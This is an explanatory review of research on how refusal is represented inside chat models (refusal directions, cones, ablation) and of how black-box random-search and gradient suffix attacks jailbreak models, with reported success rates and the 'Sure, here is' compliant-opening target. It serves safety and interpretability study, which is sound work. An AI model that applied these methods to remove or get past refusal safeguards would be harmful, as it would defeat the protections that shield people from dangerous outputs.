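# What gradient-free black-box search reveals about the geometry of refusal

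## What is refusal, and what does its geometry mean?

A chat model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. For example, it might respond to a request for help with a crime with a sentence or two of apology. Developers train models to refuse, and researchers have found many ways to undo this training. One is to add a suffix, often a meaningless string of text, after the request. Some computer searches for suffixes use the model's internal values to decide what to try next. Others use only the model's output. They change the suffix a little, compare the new output with the old, and keep the change if the score went up.

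There are more possible suffixes than any computer could test. If a search finds one that works after a feasible number of tries, either such suffixes are fairly common or the scores guide the search towards them. Both possibilities depend on the model's internal computation, so the record of a search (which suffixes were tried, how the score changed and how often the search succeeded) may carry information about how the model represents refusal. Researchers can check this on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, because they can also measure those models' internal activity directly.

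### From a prompt to a point

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. For OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models that list has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model and 24 in the smaller. Each layer computes an adjustment to every list and adds it on:

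new list = old list + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to one another only through it. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. Some newer designs keep several parallel streams, as *GHC* (2026) describes, but a single sum is still standard in modern language models.

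An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. In both gpt-oss models, this list has 2,880 entries. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, these 2,880 numbers locate a point in a 2,880-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space.

A prompt has many tokens, so to represent it as a single point, a researcher has to pick one token and one layer. The usual choice is a token just before the reply begins, because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the last one can draw on the whole prompt. This token is one of the template markers that chat software adds before and after the user's request. A suffix sits between the request and the closing markers. Because those markers are the same whatever the user writes, the suffix can change their activations only through attention.

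### Directions and separating planes

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each. The model refuses one group of prompts, whose activations average (4, 5), and answers another group, whose activations average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1, which we call a direction. An activation's projection onto this direction is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The projection is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 for the refused average and 1.4 for the answered average. The midpoint is 3.9. The points whose projection is 3.9 form a line at right angles to the direction, and in this toy model that line separates refused prompts from answered ones. With three numbers per activation, the line would be a plane, and the same term is used in 2,880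 dimensions.

A new prompt at (5, 2) has a projection of 4.6, which is on the refused side. Moving it by (4, −3), a distance of 5, leaves the projection at 4.6 because the move is parallel to the line. Moving it by (−0.6, −0.8), a distance of 1, lowers the projection to 3.6 and takes the prompt across the line. So a suffix can change the activation a lot without affecting refusal, while a small change in the right direction can undo it.

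Researchers with access to the weights can also make such moves directly. Ablation subtracts the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Ablating (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 2) gives (5, 2) − 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68), which has a projection of zero. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a difference of averages like the one above for 13 open chat models. They found a refusal direction in each, meaning a direction that reduces refusal when ablated and causes it when added.

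Real activations can look much like the toy example. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave eight open chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched in form and length. They projected the activations onto two dimensions, sampled 20 replies to each question, and fitted a line between the questions the model refused and those it answered. They then added a safety prompt, which instructs the model to behave responsibly, before each question. Different safety prompts moved the points in similar directions, usually with some component towards refusal. The harmless questions moved too, and Llama 2 refused 21% of them with its official safety prompt, up from 4% without it. Ordinary text can therefore push a prompt towards refusal, and a suffix search looks for text that pushes it away.

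But a direction that separates two groups of activations isn't necessarily one the model uses to refuse. Many studies label their prompts "harmful" and "harmless" rather than "refused" and "answered", so the direction they find may track harmfulness instead of refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that these two directions differ in Llama 3.1 8B, most of all in the late layers. An activation can also contain information that doesn't affect the model's reply. In an experiment in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), a model instructed to withhold an answer never gave it, yet a linear decoder recovered the answer every time from the token at which the model declined.

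The "geometry of refusal" therefore has to cover both where refused and answered prompts lie in activation space and which movements between them change what the model does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly to mean how refusal representations are organised, for example the angles between the refusal directions that different training methods produce.

Training creates the boundary. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and then often uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model for refusing what it should refuse and answering the rest. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse with a variant called deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason over a written policy before it replies. The wording of the training examples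 may also shape the geometry. In a case study of one small model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the repetitive openings of the training refusals to a refusal representation confined to a few dimensions; more varied openings spread it out and made it harder to ablate. Refusal training also tends to make models respond to how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question about setting off fireworks material but refusing a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a partial, harmless answer can score well, and the model's replies can no longer all be classed as either refusals or answers.

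### The suffix problem

What a search can do depends on how much access it has to the model. With the weights, it can compute everything, including gradients, which give the rate at which a score changes as the model's internal values change. The next level of access provides log-probabilities, and the lowest provides only text. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines a log-probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a token, so certainty is 0, a probability of one half is about −0.7, and one in a hundred is about −4.6. Suppose a change to the suffix raises the log-probability of a compliant opening from −9 to −7, but the model still replies with the same refusal. The log-probability shows that the change helped, but a search with access only to text has no way to detect this.

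In its plain sense, "black-box access" means access to a model's outputs only. This includes log-probabilities, which a search can read without access to the model's weights or activations. The literature on auditing AI systems usually reserves the term for the lowest level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes sampling probabilities as "grey-box" access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) does the same with log-probabilities. Commercial models may be getting harder to study at this middle, grey-box level. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message to the effect that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user reports getting none from Gemini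 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them.

The search itself is an optimisation problem with a constraint. Write q for the request, s for a suffix of n tokens, V for the vocabulary, and L(q + s) for the model's response to the two together. A judge J looks at the response and returns 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. The problem is then:

find s in Vⁿ such that J(L(q + s); q) = 1

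The suffix s must consist of tokens, so it can move an activation only to points that some string of text produces, whereas a researcher with the weights can shift it to any point. Even so, the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10⁵³ ten-token suffixes.

A judge that returns only 0 or 1 is also a poor guide, because it scores every failure alike. Most searches therefore climb a substitute score:

maximise log p(compliant opening | q + s) over s in Vⁿ

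where the compliant opening is something like "Sure, here is". The substitute rests on the observation that a model which has begun to agree often carries on. Often is not always. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, needed a separate category for replies that open by agreeing and then refuse anyway.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard gradient-based method and the natural comparison for the others. It tries to raise the substitute score described above. At each step, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens are likely to raise the score at each position in the suffix. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes only tiny changes, while swapping a token is a discrete change, so GCG runs the model on a sample of the promising swaps and keeps the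 best one. Without the gradient, the search has to propose swaps unguided and compare the outputs. GCG's suffixes vary widely in universality, the range of requests on which one suffix works. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes on the small model Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

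### Judges and success rates

The success rate, which nearly every study of suffixes reports, is the average of the judge's verdicts over a set of requests. Its meaning depends heavily on the judge. The crudest judges search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any response without one as compliance. Others are language models that read the response and grade it.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared one judge of each kind with three human experts on 100 responses. The keyword judge agreed with the experts' majority 62% of the time and GPT-4 92% of the time. Both missed 13.2% of the responses that the experts counted as successes, but the keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, against 4.8% for GPT-4. A formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*,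 turns such error rates into a bias:

expected success rate = (share of true successes caught) × α + (share of failures miscounted) × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate. Suppose a suffix really works on 10% of requests. With those error rates the keyword judge would report about 57%, and GPT-4 13%.

Model judges also differ from one another. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), agreement with human experts ranged from 72.0% for the safety classifier Llama Guard to above 90% for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Judging errors can lower the rate as well as inflate it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found 14 disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and human annotators over 200 responses, and in 13 of them GPT-4o-mini had labeled an unsafe response as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a meaningless suffix may also confuse the model into a rambling reply that a judge mistakes for compliance.

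The number of tries matters just as much. A model that samples its replies at random may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which is 98% when p is 1% and K is 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one well-known comparison gave a rival method 392 tries per request and GCG only one, then reported success rates of 89% for the rival and 31% for GCG. They also sent requests without a suffix to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. This was partly because many questions in the request set were, by their assessment, not really harmful, but crediting a suffix with a success that took dozens of tries still requires strong evidence.

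### Search records and internal measurements

Evidence about refusal comes from two sources: search records, which consist of suffixes, scores, numbers of tries and success rates, and internal measurements, which consist of activations, projections and the effects of ablating or adding a direction. A search record accurately reflects behaviour, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies as the strength of black-box audits generally, but it doesn't show the mechanism. If a log-probability rises by 2, the suffix may have moved the prompt along the refusal direction or worked in some other way.

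*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small study by Xu, collected both behavioral and activation evidence on one model, Llama 3.2 1B. For each of 800 harmful requests, Xu ran a gradient-free search for a suffix, keeping a change only when it raised the log-probability of a compliant opening. The model complied with 47 of the requests and refused 752. We can't tell from these counts alone whether the model is hard to move or the search is bad at moving it. Xu then averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply and built a detector from their distances to known examples. On held-out replies, the detector scored a random compliant reply above a random refusal 96% of the time. But that test included only 14 compliant replies, and by the eighth token a refusal and an answer already consist of different words, so some of the separation may come from the difference in text. Finding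 where a suffix has moved the prompt itself requires comparing activations with and without the suffix, before the first word of the reply.

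## Is refusal one direction, several directions or a cone?

Most measurements of refusal inside open-weight models go back to a procedure that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Later studies found other directions that also work, and one found models in which a single direction isn't enough.

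### The single direction

Arditi's team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and token they subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

For a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, averaging yields 160 candidate directions. They chose among these by effect, testing each on 32 further instructions of each kind. They wanted a direction that stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

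Write r̂ for r scaled to length 1, x for an activation and r̂ · x for its projection. The two interventions are:

addition: x becomes x + r

ablation: x becomes x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The researchers added r only at the layer it came from. They ablated r̂ at every layer and every token, so the model could not represent anything along that direction.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Ablation lowered their refusal rates and led them to give unsafe answers. Addition made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The edited models did about as well as the unedited ones on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but lost a few points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

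Some of the paper's results fit the single-direction account less well. On 159 requests from another set, HarmBench, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction had a success rate of 79.9%. That fell to 22.6% when the test included the model's default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. For Llama 2 70B, the two rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models scored between about 75% and 84% with or without the system prompt. If most of the remaining Llama 2 failures were refusals, Llama 2 can still refuse without the direction.

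Arditi and colleagues were careful about what they had shown. They called the work an existence proof, thought their extraction method was probably not the best one, and warned that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models. They also left open what the direction means: it could stand for harm or danger. (In a small experiment on one model, a suffix that worked also lowered the projection onto it.)

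### Directions found by optimisation

A difference in means gives one arrow per layer and token, so it can't show whether quite different arrows would do the same job. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such arrows directly. They required two properties of a refusal direction:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction one adds, the likelier the model is to refuse, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.
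- Surgical ablation: without the direction, the model answers harmful requests it used to refuse, and its replies to harmless requests stay the same.

They turned these properties into penalties. The procedure starts from a random arrow r and measures how improbable a compliant answer to a harmful request is with r ablated, how improbable a refusal of a harmless request is with r added, and how far ablating r shifts the replies to harmless requests. The weighted sum is the loss:

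loss = w₁ × ablation penalty + w₂ × addition penalty + w₃ × side-effect penalty

The procedure uses the gradient of the loss to turn r in many small steps that reduce the loss, until r is a usable direction. GCG also uses gradients, but to choose tokens rather than to adjust a direction inside the model.

On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised directions worked about as well as the difference in means under ablation and better on average under subtraction. They also did less damage. Ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, compared with 4.4 points for the optimised direction.

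The team then looked for whole regions of directions. A refusal cone of N dimensions consists of every arrow of the form

c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_N b_N, with no cᵢ negative and at least one above zero

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular arrows of length 1. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither entry is negative. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it and (0.6, −0.8) does not. The coefficients can't be negative because a reversed refusal direction pushes towards compliance.

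The procedure trains a cone by applying the same loss to the basis arrows and to random mixtures of them, and it makes the basis perpendicular again after each step. Wollschläger and colleagues tested each finished cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried, but as the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in a cone became much less effective. This decline was fastest in small models. Gemma 2 2B supported about four dimensions, and in the Qwen 2.5 family the decline was smaller in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models can support larger cones because their activations have more entries, with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one.

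The infinitely many directions in a cone need not correspond to different mechanisms, since two directions close together are nearly the same intervention. Better evidence that the directions have different effects comes from a test on Gemma 2 2B, in which the team sampled several directions from the cone and kept the most effective one for each request. With few samples, this worked better than drawing the same number of random replies under a single direction, so different directions got the model to answer different requests. With many samples, the advantage disappeared.

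The model generated the compliant answers used as training targets with the old difference-in-means direction ablated, and the refusals with it added. Every new direction was therefore trained to reproduce the effects of the old one, a bias the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They also can't rule out other refusal regions that the optimiser didn't find.

### Perpendicular directions that still interact

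Five perpendicular directions may not be five separate mechanisms, because ablating one can weaken another in later layers. Within a single layer, if r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation doesn't change its projection onto r. But later layers compute new activations from the altered one. Suppose the next layer adds the first entry of an activation to the second, so that (4, 5) becomes (4, 9). Ablating (1, 0) beforehand turns (4, 5) into (0, 5), and the second entry, which is the component along the perpendicular direction (0, 1), then ends at 5 instead of 9.

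In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction reduced the other's presence in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. It uses the cosine between an activation and a direction, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

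cos(x, λ) is the same with and without ablation of μ, and cos(x, μ) is the same with and without ablation of λ

With a penalty for violating this condition, the optimiser still found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference in means and of the directions found before it. Each was less effective than the difference in means, and success rates tended to be lower for directions found later, but they stayed well above those for random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

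That is good evidence that this model has more than one refusal mechanism, but it isn't conclusive, because the penalty compares cosines only at the last token of the prompt. Two directions could leave each other's cosines unchanged and still feed into the same later step.

Optimisation could also find a direction that breaks refusal when edited but that no text affects. To check this, the team used GCG to find suffixes that lowered the presence of one independent direction and raised the probability of a compliant opening. The suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests, about the same as ablating that direction, so text can affect at least one direction besides the original.

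### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful instructions the model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. Harmful instructions that the model answered lay near other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction, but near the instructions the model answers at the end of the prompt. Refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern.

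*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also tests whether the model had misjudged those instructions by the end of the prompt. The test appends a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". After a harmless instruction, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the instruction, switched the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction makes the model refuse the instruction when no question is appended. This is the strongest evidence that the two directions do different things. The paper also reports that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of harm than refusal directions do.

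However, adding either direction to harmless instructions causes refusals. A direction can therefore pass the addition test by making a request look harmful to the model, or by triggering a refusal regardless of how the request looks. Some directions in a refusal cone may work in the first way.

Other work supports the separation between harm and refusal. *HARC* reports a similar structure in five model families, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found it in a multilingual model. In that model, English and several Indian languages share nearly the same harm direction in the middle layers (cosines of 0.90 to 0.95 at layer 11), while the change that produces a refusal comes later and points in a different direction. This would explain how a model can detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse less often in one. However, a harm signal added at layer 10 of that model faded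 before it reached the output, whereas Zhao's team could cause refusals by adding a harm signal. The link from harm to refusal may therefore depend on the model or the intervention method.

Sparse autoencoders show that link in more detail. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, each with its own direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took the features closest to the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept those with the largest estimated effect on refusal and compared them across seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared for every kind. Suppressing these shared features prevented many more refusals than suppressing the features specific to one kind of harm.

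The specific features seem to act before the shared ones. Suppressing them cut the activity of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random sets of features 100 times as large cut it by 5% and 19%. Yeo and colleagues therefore interpret the specific features as representing harm and the shared ones as representing refusal. They base these labels mostly on which features recur. The search also began near the known refusal direction, so it could not have found a refusal mechanism that uses an entirely different direction.

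Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asked when the refusal direction arises. Using checkpoints released from throughout OLMo 3 7B's training, the study compared the finished chat model's refusal direction with the nearest equivalent before chat training. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, compared with 0.070 at the upper end of a matched random comparison. The base model had a faint precursor, and later training built most of the direction. A representation of moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning only rotated it. In a causal test on 42 matched pairs of requests, OLMo's refusals responded to a narrow harm signal and to little else in the moral representation. Llama 3.1 8B seemed to draw on moral content more broadly, so the relationship between refusal and moral content differs between models.

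### Smaller directions with their own jobs

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the starting point was a change in training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests in disguise, for example inside a role-play, and recorded its activations before and after. They then fitted the linear map that best turned the old activations into the new ones:

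new activation ≈ W × old activation + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every activation unchanged. The researchers broke W − I into perpendicular components and ranked them by size. The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing the largest component at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse.

The smaller components responded to features of the disguise. One at layer 14 reacted to words that set up a fictional scene, and it counteracted the main refusal component. Another reacted to an imagined scenario combined with a demand for a cheerful opening. When the researchers removed it, the model stopped refusing prompts of that type but still refused the others. A single direction fitted to refused and answered prompts would blend all these signals. Pan and colleagues found some support for this,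 since individual components had almost no overlap with such a direction, yet the best of them predicted refusal about as well as it did.

Their method shows only what one round of extra training changed, so it may miss anything the model could already recognise, such as toxic content. Even so, it suggests that refusal has one main direction and smaller ones that strengthen or weaken it depending on the prompt's wording, a structure that neither a single direction nor a cone describes.

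### Tests from 2026

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests for things a chatbot cannot do. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and benign prompts together. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, one direction produced replies about not being human, while another produced short, confused replies. At the strengths used for the main results, most refusal rates were above 90%, which leaves little room to detect differences between directions.

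The paper's ablation results suggest a shared component. Ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories together turned 81.1% of Gemma's refusals into answers, while ablating the best single-category direction did so for 14.1%. The 14.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction removes most safety refusals, so the 81.1% figure is safer to rely on.

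Some of the overlap that Joad and colleagues measured between their Gemma directions may be chance. They took the directions from a token just before the reply, and Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at this kind of token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four open-weight models. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can easily have cosines of 0.4 or 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 would be a sign of strong overlap if the activations varied along thousands of dimensions, because two random directions would then almost always be close to perpendicular.

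Wang, Miehling and colleagues ran a more direct test in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026). They looked for the smallest number of dimensions that gives full control, meaning that further dimensions improve neither addition nor ablation. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, extracting the directions in three ways. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both models. All three extraction methods gave a working direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama.

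Wang and colleagues also tested refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the model to decline every request. Ablating the safety direction barely affected these refusals. Five dimensions extracted specifically for general refusal didn't give reliable control either. Ablating them did little in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. The extraction method may partly explain this, because they took the activations for general refusals at the end of a finished reply. The activations that mark a completed refusal may differ from those that cause the model to refuse.

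Some newer models don't fit the one-dimensional result even for harmful requests. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. The table gives success rates on harmful requests after ablation, judged by a language model.

| Model | No ablation | Difference in means | Winninger's method: 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
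|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

In Qwen 3 8B, ablating three directions reduced refusals far more than ablating one, which had little effect. Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models unchanged. The first direction still mattered most, since ablation was much less effective without it.

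The extra directions failed the other half of the test, which was to cause refusals when added to harmless prompts. In Qwen 3 8B, the second direction caused some refusals but soon reduced the replies to nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. They are therefore not refusal directions by the standard of Wollschläger and colleagues. They may carry something that refusal depends on without being able to cause a refusal. Winninger says an implementation error could also explain the asymmetry. Winninger also calls the measurement of refusal the study's main problem, because changing a judge's instructions can change its scores.

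### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different things. Wang and colleagues counted how many dimensions are needed to control refusal, while a refusal cone shows how many are available. One dimension can be enough even when five are available. Similarly, opening any one of several switches wired in series turns off a lamp, so finding one switch that works doesn't tell you how many others there are.

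Evidence from the weights also points to redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for selecting the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal. In four models the two selections overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet either was enough to install refusal.

Researchers disagree about the shape of the set of working directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) objects that a cone's perpendicular basis favours directions that are far apart. It proposes that refusal lies on a manifold, a continuous and possibly curved surface, which many closely related directions express. The existing experiments don't settle this, because an optimiser restricted to perpendicular directions will return perpendicular directions if any work, whether or not the directions between and beyond them also work.

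Findings differ most on whether ablating one direction is enough to remove refusal. It was enough for most of the models from 2024, but not for Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Size alone can't be the reason, because Arditi and colleagues had a 78% success rate ablating one direction in the older Qwen 72B. Qwen 3 models reason at length before they reply, so a direction taken from the end of the prompt might miss a decision that comes later. Reblitz-Richardson found that gpt-oss-20b's reasoning could move it toward or away from refusing. But the two smallest Qwen 3 models also reason, and ablating one direction removed many of their refusals. The cause may be a combination of size and reasoning, or a difference in how the developer trained the models.

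If removing one direction is enough to stop refusal, a suffix has to lower only one projection, and any of several may work. If the remaining directions can sustain refusal, as in Qwen 3 8B, a suffix has to lower several projections at once. Gemma 2 2B falls in between. Ablating one independent direction stopped it from refusing some requests, and ablating each further direction stopped it from refusing more.

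## How does random search find a suffix, and what did it find?

A gradient-free search never measures a projection, only a score, usually the log-probability of a compliant opening. The simplest version, random search, changes a small part of the suffix at random and scores the result. With q for the request and s for the suffix as before, S for the score and s′ for the altered suffix, the rule is:

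s becomes s′ if S(q + s′) > S(q + s); otherwise s stays as it is

Random search keeps one candidate suffix at a time, unlike searches that keep a population of them. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) adapted the method from a 1963 paper by Leonard Rastrigin on controlling systems with many parameters. The method contains nothing specific to refusal, so its success depends on the model. Small changes to the suffix have to produce detectable changes in the score, and improvements have to lead to further improvements.

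### A toy search

Suppose that refusal depends only on a prompt's projection onto one direction, and that a request lies 10 units inside the refused side. The suffix has twenty positions, and each token at each position shifts the prompt along that direction by a fixed amount. These amounts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, with positive shifts pointing away from refusal. The model complies if the twenty shifts add up to 10 or more.

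Filling every position at random gives a total with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24. A total of at least 10 is 4.47 standard deviations or more above the mean, which happens about 4 times in a million, so drawing whole suffixes at random would take about 260,000 tries on average to reach it.

A search that uses the score can start from neutral tokens, which contribute nothing. It tries 50 tokens at the first position, keeping each one that beats the current best. The position ends up with the best of the 50, which on average lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean and so contributes about 1.1. The search then does the same at the next position. Nine positions add about 10.1, so the search crosses the line after roughly 450 evaluations, with eleven positions unchanged.

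The difference grows quickly with the margin. If the request lay 20 units inside the refused side, a random suffix would succeed about twice in 10¹⁹ tries, while the guided search would need eighteen positions and 900 evaluations. A successful search is therefore weak evidence that working suffixes are common, but better evidence that the score leads towards them.

A yes-or-no verdict mostly can't do this, because it scores every failure alike. From the neutral start, a single token would have to contribute all 10 units, which is twenty standard deviations, so the search has to go back to drawing whole suffixes. The verdict becomes useful only near the boundary. From a total of 9.5, about one token in six at an unused position would make the model comply. For services that return only text, *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) suggests making a graded score from the reply, for example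 by having another model rate it.

### Do the contributions of tokens add up?

The toy example assumes additivity, meaning that a token shifts the prompt by the same amount whatever the other positions contain. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes refusal in similar terms. It defines a gap as the model's score for a refusing first word minus its score for a compliant one. A suffix succeeds when its tokens' reductions add up to at least the initial gap. This sum is true by definition, because each token's effect is measured after the earlier tokens have been added. Additivity is an assumption only if a token is taken to have the same effect in every context.

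A result about text classifiers has the same form as the toy calculation. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives an upper limit, which holds with a chosen probability, on how many tokens one must append to a text to flip a classifier's decision. In words, the limit is:

evidence in the text ÷ (spread of a token's accidental effect × extremeness of the best token in the vocabulary)

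The toy calculation is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 2.25) = 8.9, rounded up to nine. But the theorem is about classifiers that learn chance associations between tokens and classes. In a chat model, attention lets each token change what the others contribute.

The evidence from real suffixes is mixed. *Mask-GCG* (2025) deleted tokens from finished suffixes made by GCG and two related methods, and restored them if the score got worse. On average it could remove only 1.5% to 7.5% of the tokens, depending on the method and the suffix length. The effect is therefore spread over nearly every position, which fits the idea that many small shifts add up. But tokens that work only in combination would also be hard to delete.

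The effect of suffix length is harder to reconcile with additivity. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that on Gemma 7B, beyond a certain length, longer suffixes reached worse scores in the same number of steps, whereas in the toy example extra positions can only help. They attribute this to a complicated score landscape. Very long suffixes also tended to make the model answer an unrelated request, so the reply could open with the compliant word and still contain nothing harmful.

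### The 2024 results

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and counted an attack as successful only when GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the reply its highest score. They placed each request inside a long prompt written by hand to get the model to comply, then used random search to optimize a suffix within that prompt. Some searches started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. R2D2 is a model trained to resist GCG. Dashes mark combinations missing from the paper's main tables.

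| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and search | Prompt and search from a solved suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| R2D2, original prompt | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, prompt with a different structure | 90% | 100% | – |

(For Llama 2 7B with search, the paper's text gives 48% instead of 50%.)

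Llama 3 8B gives the clearest evidence that small edits can lead gradually from refusal to compliance. The prompt alone never worked, but random search, which accepts only edits that make the compliant word more likely, then succeeded on all 50 requests. Each request therefore had a chain of small edits that made that word more and more likely until the model complied. Across the models, one run was usually enough, so the search can't have got stuck very often.

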